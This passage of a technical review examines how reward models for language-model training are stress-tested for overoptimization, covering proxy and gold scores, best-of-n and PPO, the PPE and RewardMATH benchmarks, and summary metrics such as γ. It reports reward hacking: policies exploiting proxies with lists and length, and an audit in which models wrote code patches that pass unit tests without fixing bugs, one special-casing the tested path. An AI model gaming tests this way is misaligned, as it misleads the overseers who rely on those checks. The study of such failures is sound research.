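| Raychev and colleagues | 32B, Qwen3 | 0.6B–14B, Qwen3 | 0.6B–8B, Qwen3 | Online DPO |

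Aouad and colleagues supplied a clean formula for the effect of data, which the original results lacked. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each one. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Under either formula, each equal gain in score requires more additional data than the last. The pattern persisted when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. They did not train any policies, so the result covers only selection among a fixed policy's responses.

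Raychev and colleagues trained policies on creative writing using online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs of stories from the current policy and trains it on the proxy's choices. Their proxies are language models that pick the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct proxies produced the policy with the higher peak gold score. These policies also fell less from their peak, by an average of 60 points on the Elo scale (a rating computed from wins and losses), compared with 130 for the others. The two kinds of proxy also differed in training method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

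Policy size mattered more here than in the original study. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the gold score peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of training for the two smallest policies. This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence rather than by training steps.

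### Running a stress test

The starting policy should be the one developers intend to train, or a closely related one, because the best reward model can differ between policies.

For best-of-n, values of n spaced by powers of two work well, since d depends on log n. Going up to 8,192 covers 8.0 nats, and each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. A single batch of N responses per prompt is enough for the whole curve. Rank the batch by proxy reward from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated gold score for best-of-n is then

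sum over ranks i of gold(i) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

The fraction is the probability that response i is the best of n responses drawn at random from the batch. This happens when the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. When n equals N, the estimate depends on a single response per prompt, so N should be several times the largest n of interest.

The stress test requires considerable computing. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested published reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 responses to each, and had to score over 500,000 responses per reward model.

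Reinforcement learning results vary between runs, so averaging over three random seeds, as Coste and colleagues did for their main PPO results, is a sensible minimum. Recent studies measure the gold score every 10 to 25 training steps. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints are also about evenly spaced in d, the square root of the KL divergence. Training should continue well past the apparent peak in the gold score, because a brief dip may be noise.

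In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead trained a separate policy almost to convergence at each of several KL penalties, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run may not have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence. This gives a fairer comparison between reward models but takes many more runs.

At each checkpoint, the log should include the responses, their proxy and gold scores, their length and the KL divergence. Saving the responses makes it possible to score the whole run later with a second gold model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies rewards built from lists of criteria, also tracks the share of criteria that the proxy accepts but the gold model rejects. That figure can reveal exploits while the average gold score is still rising.

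KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing different optimizers. Suppose a policy learns to open every reply with a harmless phrase that it used to write once in 20,000 replies. Its KL divergence from the original policy is now 9.9 nats, the same as for best-of-54,000, but its replies are no better or worse. PPO makes many changes that have little to do with the reward, and Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. In the tests by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats, while the PPO plots extended to 150. Choi and colleagues found that a policy trained with DPO gained only about half as much as their idealized policy at the same divergence.

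Plotting the gold score against the proxy reward makes the curves for PPO and best-of-n look much more alike. But this plot can only compare optimizers on the same proxy, because different proxies use different scales.

### Errors that the proxy and the gold model share

The procedure's weakness is that the gold model is itself a flawed reward model. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that does the same counts as accurate. The curve therefore shows how well the proxy continues to match the gold model, but is little evidence of how far both depart from human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that correlation between reward models may keep their results from applying to real settings.

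To measure how much reward models have in common, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The researchers then used one reward model to select responses by best-of-n and scored the selected responses with the others. Reward models from the same pretrained version rated these responses significantly higher than reward models from the other versions did. A gold model that shares its pretraining with the proxy will therefore tend to overrate the same responses as the proxy, making the proxy look more robust than it is.

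A second comparison used two different judges as the gold signal. The researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning, then evaluated them with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more overoptimization. The two judges differed in both model family and training data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

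Some exploits worked on all five reward models in a group, each trained from a different pretrained version. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers.

To see how such an exploit can stay hidden, suppose the proxy and the gold model both score a list 0.5 points higher than the same answer in prose, while readers find it 0.5 points worse. If the share of lists rises from 8% to 50%, both models' average scores go up by 0.21, so the stress test would show an improvement even though true quality went down by 0.21.

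This also affects conclusions about remedies. Coste and colleagues combined five proxies into an ensemble, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. Both methods eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n, even with 25% of the labels flipped, and under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem, even when the members came from different pretrained versions, unlike those in Coste and colleagues' study. One likely reason the results differ is that Coste and colleagues used a gold model both to label the data and to judge the result, so errors in its labels could not count against the ensemble. The studies also used different tasks and models, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

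The same doubt applies to the newest results. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model, proxies and policies all belong to the Qwen3 family, and the gold model gives its verdicts directly, as the more successful proxies do. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct proxy's best policy began with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy, the direct proxies' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

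### Independent gold models and human checks

The usual remedy is to use a gold model from another family. This works best for testing an existing reward model trained on human preferences. If the new gold model also labels the proxy's training data, as in the study by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy can still learn the gold model's errors.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three gold models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini did the checking, the training reward kept rising while the reward from the three gold models levelled off. The problem also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the policy's score peaked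 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Independent reward models can still share the same grading criteria. When a policy was trained with a stronger checker, judges given the criteria preferred it to the starting model, while judges without them preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Switching to a judge from another model family would not have exposed this, because the fault lay in the criteria.

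An independent gold model can also raise false alarms if it is biased against a particular feature. If it scores answers with lists lower than readers would, for example, its score may fall while the answers are improving. A constant bias is harmless because, as *Rubric Dropout* points out, it shifts the whole curve and can't make the gold score fall while the proxy reward rises.

Human checks can settle such cases, but small samples won't detect small changes. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 80 comparisons and 3 points with 1,000. The most useful comparison is between responses from when the gold score peaked and those from the end of training, because it directly tests whether the measured decline is real. If both scores are still rising, comparing the latest responses with the starting policy's can reveal an exploit shared by both reward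 models. People can also prefer answers that only look correct, and adding raters won't remove that error. In mathematics and some other fields, an answer checker can serve as the gold signal instead.

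## What do tasks with checkable answers add?

For some tasks, a program can supply the gold signal. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known solution. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the new code with chosen inputs and check the outputs. A program can also check whether a response follows simple instructions, such as a request to answer in exactly three paragraphs. Each check returns a pass or a fail and takes very little compute.

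Checkable tasks also separate a reward model's faults from disagreement among people, which limits accuracy on human preferences. If a program decides which response is right, a reward model with 70% accuracy made actual errors on the other 30% of pairs. Kim and colleagues chose mathematics for their study of overoptimization so that human disagreement could not explain any faults they found in the tests of reward models.

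A checker can also expose failures that a gold reward model might share. In *Reward Under Attack*, policies trained against process reward models, which grade a solution step by step, earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. A gold model that also rewarded careful-sounding reasoning could have rated those solutions highly.

### How PPE builds a test set

Frick, Li and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). One part consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other part, the correctness data, contains 81,760 responses graded by programs.

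The correctness data uses prompts from five existing benchmarks. Four language models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, 32 times per prompt. The researchers then dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were correct, with a few exceptions. They kept up to 128 prompts per model and benchmark, for a total of 2,555. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

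| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy of nine reward models | Accuracy of a length-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 0.54–0.77 | 0.48 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.63–0.79 | 0.50 |
| GPQA | Science | 0.53–0.59 | 0.48 |
| MBPP-Plus | Coding | 0.44–0.74 | 0.31 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.54–0.64 | 0.52 |

Using several benchmarks matters because a reward model's accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked 73% of the mathematics pairs correctly but only 44% of the coding pairs, which is worse than guessing.

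Taking all 32 responses from one model makes the test harder because the reward model can't succeed by recognizing which model wrote the better answer. The errors are also ones that a model makes, not bugs that someone inserted. Using four source models reduces the risk that the results reflect the quirks of one model.

With 32 responses, one can also plot best-of-n curves up to n = 32, or about 2.5 nats of KL divergence. This is only the start of the range reinforcement learning can reach, but on the coding prompts many reward models already picked worse answers as n grew. The best possible result is known exactly, which is rarely true with human preferences. If 8 of the 32 responses are correct, four random draws include a correct one 70% of the time, so a perfect reward model would score 70% at best-of-4, while random choice would score 25%.

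The 10% and 90% limits leave prompts with between 4 and 28 correct responses, where the reward model's choice matters. But they also remove some of the most informative failures. If 31 of 32 responses are correct and the reward model gives its top score to the wrong one, it may have an exploitable flaw, yet PPE drops the prompt. Which prompts pass the filter also depends on the models that generated the responses. A strong model from 2026 would solve most of these MATH problems nearly every time, so a test built from its responses would need harder problems.

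The correctness data separates the reward models from a length-only baseline more clearly than the human votes do. The baseline agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, which puts it ahead of three of the nine reward models, but it averages 46% on the correctness data, below all nine. One of the three models it beats on human votes, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, has the second-highest average on correctness.

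### RewardMATH: one correct solution against nine

A test with checkable answers can still be flawed if the choice of responses reveals which one is correct. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) found this problem in RewardBench's mathematics pairs and built a replacement, RewardMATH.

In RewardBench, people wrote every correct solution and a version of GPT-4 wrote every incorrect one. People tend to skip steps, and Kim and colleagues later found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for the machine-written ones. A reward model could therefore do well just by preferring shorter solutions.

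RewardMATH uses the same 500 problems but has GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution step by step, then compares it with nine incorrect ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the incorrect solutions come from a pool of 14 models. The main score is listwise accuracy, the share of problems where the correct solution outscores all nine incorrect ones. Random scores would give 10%.

*AceMath* (2024) reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of the drop comes from the format, because RewardMATH requires a reward model to score the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones. A model that won each comparison 95% of the time, independently, would win all nine only 63% of the time.

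The format can't explain everything, though. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested 14 reward models on several versions of the mathematics test. One, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, scored 95.1% on RewardBench's pairs. Its score fell to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions and the incorrect ones stayed the same, so most of its apparent skill had come from the difference in style.

The table compares five of the 14 reward models. The last column shows how often the solution each reward model picked as the best of 64 had the right final answer. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote the solutions.

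| Reward model | RewardBench format | One against nine | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% | 37.8% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 7.0% | 26.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 59.4% | 52.8% |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0 | 60.4% | 7.2% | 29.6% |

They also gave each reward model a single number for overoptimization, based on its best-of-n curve. Scores in the RewardBench format had an r² of 0.03 with this number, so they accounted for about 3% of its variation. For the one-against-nine format, r² was 0.94. Most of the improvement did not depend on having nine incorrect solutions, since r² was already 0.82 with a rewritten correct solution and just one incorrect solution from a randomly chosen model.

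The benchmark and the overoptimization curves used the same 500 problems, which could have inflated these figures. But the pattern also holds on 390 problems from China's college entrance exam, which none of the test versions used. The published scores give an r² of 0.83 between one-against-nine accuracy and best-of-64 accuracy on the exam, compared with 0.05 for the RewardBench format. Leaving out the two strongest reward models lowers the 0.83 to 0.72. This is good evidence that RewardMATH predicts selection results in mathematics, at least for these 14 reward models.

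### How exact is the checker?

A program that checks a final answer against the solution must first find that answer in the response, and it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "one half" where the key has 0.5. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers in that form, the checker's error can look like overoptimization. Suppose the checker misses 20% of correct answers written in words, and selection by the reward model raises the share of correct answers that are written in words from 10% to 60%. Measured accuracy then falls from 68.6% to 61.6%, even if true accuracy stays at 70%.

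A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. Frick and colleagues set the 10% limit partly to remove prompts on which a model guessed the right option and gave nonsensical reasons. The limit probably misses many of these prompts. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would get at least 4 of 32 answers right about 97% of the time. With the ten options typical of MMLU-Pro, it would do so about 40% of the time. Real models favour some options over others, so the true figures will differ.

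A good reward model loses accuracy when it gives a low score to a nonsensical response that happens to end in the right multiple-choice letter. This may be one reason all nine reward models scored below 0.60 on GPQA, although the questions may also just be too hard for them.

For code, the main risk is that the tests are too weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Rajan asked language models to write code changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared the behaviour of each passing change with that of the reference fix.

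Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Different behavior is not always wrong, and counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%. These figures measure how often a capable model can find a gap in a task's tests when it looks for one, not how often ordinary responses pass because of such a gap.

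For ordinary responses, Rajan's audit of training data is more informative. It covered 873 patches that passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case that the bug report describes. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. One of the 60 contained an exception for the exact path that the test checked. A second model reviewed the same cases. The two models agreed that 6.4% of the 873 were wrong, and at least one of them judged 10.5% wrong. No person labelled any of the cases. The first model's figure for a second training set was 5.4%, and an audit of a third found 2.3%, so no single error rate applies to unit tests.

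These percentages are shares of the accepted patches, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. If 40 of 100 patches pass, 6.9% of those 40 are wrong, and all 60 rejected patches are wrong, then the tests have accepted about 2.8 of the 62.8 wrong patches, a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Overly strict tests can make a reward model look worse than it is, though the problem is probably less common in easier tasks.

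### When true exploits are rare

Small checker errors can swamp a measurement of something rarer. Let e be the share of a reward model's top-scoring responses that are wrong, and therefore exploits. If the checker rejects a share r of correct responses and accepts a share a of wrong ones, then

measured exploit rate = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)r.

With r = 3% and a = 5%, the results are:

| True exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Share of flagged responses that are real exploits |
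|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 24% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 63% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 89% |

The checker's errors hardly matter when the true rate is 20%, but when it is 1%, the measured rate is almost four times the true rate. About three-quarters of the responses flagged at that 1% rate are correct answers that the checker rejected.

Solving the formula for e gives an estimate that depends heavily on r. With a measured rate of 3.9%, the estimate of e is 2% if r is 2%, 1% if r is 3%, and zero if r is 4%. Estimating r from 1,000 correct responses would leave a margin of error of about one percentage point, as large as the exploit rate.

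Reading only the flagged responses takes less work. Among 10,000 top-scoring responses with a true exploit rate of 1%, the checker would flag about 392, which would include 95 of the 100 exploits. Finding the other five would require sampling from the roughly 9,600 responses that the checker accepted.

Rajan's audit had a similar problem. An earlier version reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch. On three of those 14, every passing patch was actually the reference fix, and dropping the three from the count gave the 22.4% above. When the attacking model could not see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched the fix.

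Comparisons between reward models are more reliable than absolute rates. If r and a are the same for two reward models, the checker's errors shrink the measured difference slightly but don't reverse the ranking. This doesn't hold if one reward model prefers responses that the checker tends to misjudge, as in the example of answers written in words.

### Do the results transfer to open-ended tasks?

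Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that no exact checker exists for creative writing or open-ended questions, where several answers may be good and quality depends on context. A reward model's results on mathematics are useful for judging it on these tasks only if it has the same faults on both.

The PPE scores suggest that reward models' rankings on human preferences carry over only partly to tasks with checkable answers. Across the nine reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on human votes and average accuracy on the correctness data is about 0.4. Athene-RM-70B comes first on both and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B comes last on both, but the order in between changes a lot. When Frick and colleagues had people vote on policies trained with these reward models, accuracy on human preferences predicted the results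 better than the correctness scores did.

Kim and colleagues tried to extend their test design to code and safety, using three good and three bad responses per prompt from several models. They compared nine reward models' scores with their results in best-of-16 selection. For code, their design predicted the results better than RewardBench did. For safety, r² was not significant, although the rank correlation was above 0.6. With nine reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the safety result is weak evidence. The gold signal for safety was also weaker, because it relied on GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as a refusal or not.

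A checker that looks only at the final answer can't detect flattery, false confidence or an unpleasant tone, because none of these changes whether the answer is right. Even a small difference in question format can hide a problem. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a multiple-choice checker would have missed the loss of accuracy on open-ended factual questions.

Adding checkable instructions to open-ended prompts helps a little. A program can confirm that a story is under 300 words and mentions a lighthouse, so it can detect when a reward model prefers stories that ignore these instructions, but it can't measure the story's quality. The stories with identical first lines in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues could all have passed such a check.

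## Can an overoptimization curve be reduced to one number?

A stress test produces a curve for each reward model. To rank the models, a developer choosing between them needs a rule that turns each curve into a number, but two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of curves in opposite orders.

### Peak, drop and area

Write G(d) for the average gold score at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting policy's score set to 0. Let D be the largest distance tested. The simplest summaries are:

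- peak score = the highest value of G(d) for d up to D
- peak location = the d, KL divergence or n at which G reaches that value
- drop = peak score − G(D)
- area = ∫ G(d) dd, taken from 0 to D

Dividing the area by D gives the average gain over the range.

Suppose two reward models have these gold curves under best-of-n:

A: G(d) = d(1 − 0.25d)

B: G(d) = d(0.6 − 0.05d)

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
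| Gold score at n = 16 (d = 1.35) | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gold score at n = 1,024 (d = 2.44) | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| Peak score up to n = 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Peak location | n ≈ 147 | beyond 1,024 |
| Drop by n = 1,024 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Area up to n = 1,024 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

The curves cross at d = 2, or about 147 samples. A developer who plans to draw 16 samples per prompt should choose A, and one who plans to draw 1,024 should choose B. Anyone who reports a single score therefore has to state its range. Even when the range extends to n = 1,024, the area under the curve is larger for A because it includes A's early lead, and it stays larger up to about 22,000 samples.

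The peak location is hard to measure. B's formula puts its peak at 36 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10^16 samples to reach it, so a real test could only show that the peak lies beyond the range. A's peak is inside the range but very flat. Its gold score stays within 0.04 of the maximum from about n = 34 to n = 860, so a small measurement error could move the apparent peak almost anywhere in that interval.

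Noise also inflates the peak score. If ten checkpoints have the same true gold score, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest measurement will be about 0.08 too high on average, and so will the measured drop, although the true score never fell. Choosing the peak on half of the prompts and measuring its score on the other half removes this bias.

A peak score does not measure what happens after the peak. The full gold curves that Raychev and colleagues published include late reversals that would be hidden if only the best checkpoint were reported. *Rubric Dropout* reports both the peak and the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, which is less noisy than the score at a single final checkpoint.

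The same study also reports the gap between proxy and gold scores, which is a different measure from the drop in the gold score. In its medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The gap widened by 15 points, from 29 to 44, but only about 3 of those points came from a fall in the gold score, and the rest came from the proxy's rise. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the two, in economic terms. It calls reward that true quality doesn't back a "rent" and the fall in gold reward a "deadweight loss".

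### The three summaries in PPE

For the checkable tasks in PPE, Frick and colleagues reduce each best-of-n curve, from n = 1 to n = 32, to three numbers. The maximum score is the highest point on the curve, and the end score is its value at n = 32. The third is the mean squared error against the best available response:

error = (1/32) × sum over n from 1 to 32 of E[(g(selected) − g(best available))²],

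where g is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and E is the average over random sets of n responses.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong response although a correct one was available, and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the average height of a perfect selector's curve minus the average height of the reward model's curve. On a fixed set of responses, ranking reward models by this error is the same as ranking them by the area under their curves, with n on the horizontal axis instead of d. Using n puts half of the weight on n = 17 to 32, where d rises only from 1.38 to 1.58.

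The maximum score can hide a failure because it can't fall below the score at n = 1, which is the accuracy of a random pick. A reward model that does worse than a random pick at every larger n would still get that score. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward ties for fourth of the nine main reward models by maximum score (0.565) but comes last by end score (0.462). The error ranks all nine in the same order as the end score.

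None of the three summaries predicted well how people voted on the policies trained with these reward models. Averaged over the four source models, the rank correlation with the policies' scores from human votes is about 0.15 for the maximum and end scores and about 0.4 for the error. With nine reward models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance. Frick and colleagues trained the policies with DPO on responses sampled in advance, and suggest that the summaries may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

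### The degree of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues proposed a single score in 2025, the degree of overoptimization, written γ. They fit the best-of-n formula d(α − βd) to the measured points and compute

γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd,

with both integrals running from 0 to the largest distance tested. They describe f as the fitted curve for the gold reward model and g as the fitted curve for the proxy. Lower values are better, and 0 means that the curves coincide. (Wen and colleagues use the same name for gold reward as a fraction of proxy reward, where higher is better.)

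The description of f and g can be read in two ways. Both curves might follow the responses the proxy selects, with f giving their gold score and g their proxy score. γ would then measure how far the proxy exaggerates the improvement. Or both curves might show gold scores, with f for the responses the gold signal would select and g for those the proxy selects. γ would then measure how much of the possible improvement the proxy misses.

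The published values fit the missed-improvement version much better. They range from 0.42 to 0.99 across 14 reward models, with answer accuracy as the gold signal and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy. Gaps between raw scores would be unlikely to stay in such a narrow range, because these reward models use unrelated scales. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b has the worst value, 0.994, and its selections were barely better than random.

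As long as g stays below f, the missed-improvement version simplifies to

γ = 1 − (area under g) / (area under f).

The area under f is the same for every reward model tested on the same policy and problems, so γ ranks them exactly as the area under the gold curve does. γ is close to the average, over the whole range, of one minus Wen and colleagues' normalised drop ratio. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a γ of 0.457, so selecting with it gained about 54% of the area that perfect selection would have gained.

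### How well γ predicts results

Kim and colleagues measured γ in their stress test on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with n up to 1,024. They then compared γ with the accuracy of best-of-64 selection and of policies trained with PPO. They lacked the resources to run PPO with every reward model, so the PPO comparisons cover 10 reward models for one policy and 9 for the other.

The table gives r² values calculated from the published results for each reward model. The last column uses best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 as the predictor instead of γ.

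| Outcome | Reward models | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, MATH500 | 14 | 0.99 | – |
| Best-of-64, Chinese college entrance exam | 14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPO, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| PPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The 0.99 is nearly guaranteed, because best-of-64 accuracy is a point on the same kind of curve that γ summarizes, measured on the same problems. The exam result is better evidence, because γ was not computed from those problems. But best-of-64 accuracy predicts the exam result as well as γ does, using a sixteenth of the responses.

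The PPO results are the most interesting because PPO optimizes differently from best-of-n. An r² above 0.7 is high for this literature. γ also does slightly better than best-of-64 accuracy, though the difference is unreliable with so few reward models. The policies' accuracies span only about 4 percentage points (26.0% to 30.2% for MetaMATH and 25.2% to 29.4% for Llama), and each has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the ordering is probably noise.

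Kim and colleagues also computed γ with a strong reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B, as the gold signal. For the Llama policy, this version adds little independent support. Excluding the gold model, the accuracy-based γ is almost exactly 1.76 times the gold-model γ for 12 of the 13 reward models, which is too regular for the two to be separate measurements.

### What γ can get wrong

γ doesn't isolate overoptimization. Independent noise can't cause overoptimization, but a reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy whose only flaw is such noise would still have a γ of 0.19 if γ measures missed improvement, or 0.53 if γ measures exaggeration on a common scale. In the crossing example, if perfect selection follows f(d) = d, A has a γ of 0.41 and B has 0.48 at n = 1,024. A has the better (lower) γ, although only A's gold score has started to fall.

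Because γ is an area, it depends on the range of n tested. Ending the test at n = 16 would lower A's γ to 0.23 and B's to 0.44, so γ values from studies with different ranges aren't comparable.

Taking the definition to mean exaggeration, and putting the proxy's own scores into g, creates two further problems. One is that γ depends on the scale of those scores. Doubling them all changes γ but leaves every selection the same. Setting the starting average to zero removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale. Gao and colleagues could rescale their proxies using the strength of the gold model's preferences, because the gold model had labelled all their data. Reward models trained on different human datasets have no such common reference.

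The other problem is that γ has the gold area in its denominator, so it grows without limit as that area falls toward zero and turns negative below zero. With a proxy area of 2, halving the gold area from 0.2 to 0.1 raises γ from 9 to 19. The missed-improvement version avoids this because it divides by the gain from perfect selection. It exceeds 1 only when the proxy makes the responses worse on average, and one reward model scored 1.018 with the Llama policy.

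*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, deals with scale by estimating a conversion factor, c, during training:

regret gap = proxy gain − c × gold gain.

The conversion factor c is the slope of proxy against gold over the first tenth of training. If the proxy rises by 2 for each point of gold, c is 2, and a later proxy gain of 6 with a gold gain of 2 leaves a gap of 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. The method assumes that the two rewards move together at first. If the policy is already exploiting the proxy by then, c will include some of the proxy gain from exploitation. The study also tracks the correlation between proxy and gold over a moving window, which needs no common scale. But this correlation can drop toward zero when both rewards have levelled off and only noise is left.

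Fitting a curve can also introduce error. If the true gold score is 1 − exp(−1.5d), it rises toward 1 and never falls. But fitting d(α − βd) to it at evenly spaced distances up to n = 1,024 gives roughly d(1.06 − 0.29d), which peaks at 0.98 near n = 80 and falls to 0.88. The area under the curve changes only from 1.79 to 1.76, so this error affects γ much less than it affects a fitted peak or drop. The trapezoidal rule also gives the area directly from the measured points, without a fit. A fit is harder to justify for the proxy's own scores, since Gao and colleagues tried to model those curves and found no satisfactory formula.

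### The danger of matching γ too closely

Measuring γ takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 evaluation designs to find a benchmark that could predict it with less. The designs that matched γ most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results.

Two of the designs can be compared directly because they use the same responses, three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem. The strict score counts a problem as a success only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one. The lenient score is the share of the nine correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model orders properly. For the MetaMATH policy, the strict score correlates better with γ (r² of 0.94 against 0.89) but worse with PPO accuracy (0.74 against 0.83). For the Llama policy, the lenient score again predicts PPO accuracy slightly better, at 0.82 against 0.78.

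Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two optimizers. Best-of-n depends on which response ranks first, whereas PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a strict ranking. Since γ comes from best-of-n curves, a benchmark tuned to match it can become specialized to best-of-n. They compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than as a design target. The differences in r² are small for a sample of 9 or 10 reward models, so the evidence for the warning is suggestive at best, but the reasoning applies to any score derived from a single optimizer.

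### What to publish with the number

The gold scores at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 are only eleven numbers per reward model, and readers can use them to approximate every summary of the gold curve over whatever range they care about. With the scores of the responses that the gold signal itself would select, they can also compute γ. The equivalent data for PPO are the gold score and KL divergence at each checkpoint, for every seed.

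Researchers who report a single number should also state the range of optimization it covers, the starting policy, the optimizer and the gold signal. If the number is based on an area, they should also state the horizontal axis, because n, d and KL divergence weight the curve differently. For best-of-n, it is safer to give the range in n than in KL divergence, because the usual KL formula is only an upper bound. If the number compares proxy rewards with gold rewards, researchers should explain how they put the two on one scale.

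An easy way to add a margin of error is to resample the prompts with replacement a thousand times and recompute the summary each time. Using the same resampled prompts for both reward models gives a margin for the difference between them. This margin is usually narrower than the separate margins suggest. A peak at the largest n tested should be reported as "beyond n = 1,024", because the curve may still be rising.

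## Can best-of-n sampling stand in for reinforcement learning?

Most stress tests rely on best-of-n sampling, mainly because it takes less compute, even when the developer wants the reward model for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 responses to each test prompt, then scored the same responses with 113 reward models. Reinforcement learning needs at least one training run per reward model, and they did it with only 17 reward models.

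A single pool of responses is also enough to compute the gold score at every n up to the pool size, using the rank-weighted average from stress tests. In a pool of four, ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, the weights for n = 2 are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Only the weights change with n, so the same responses and scores can be reused for the rest of the curve.

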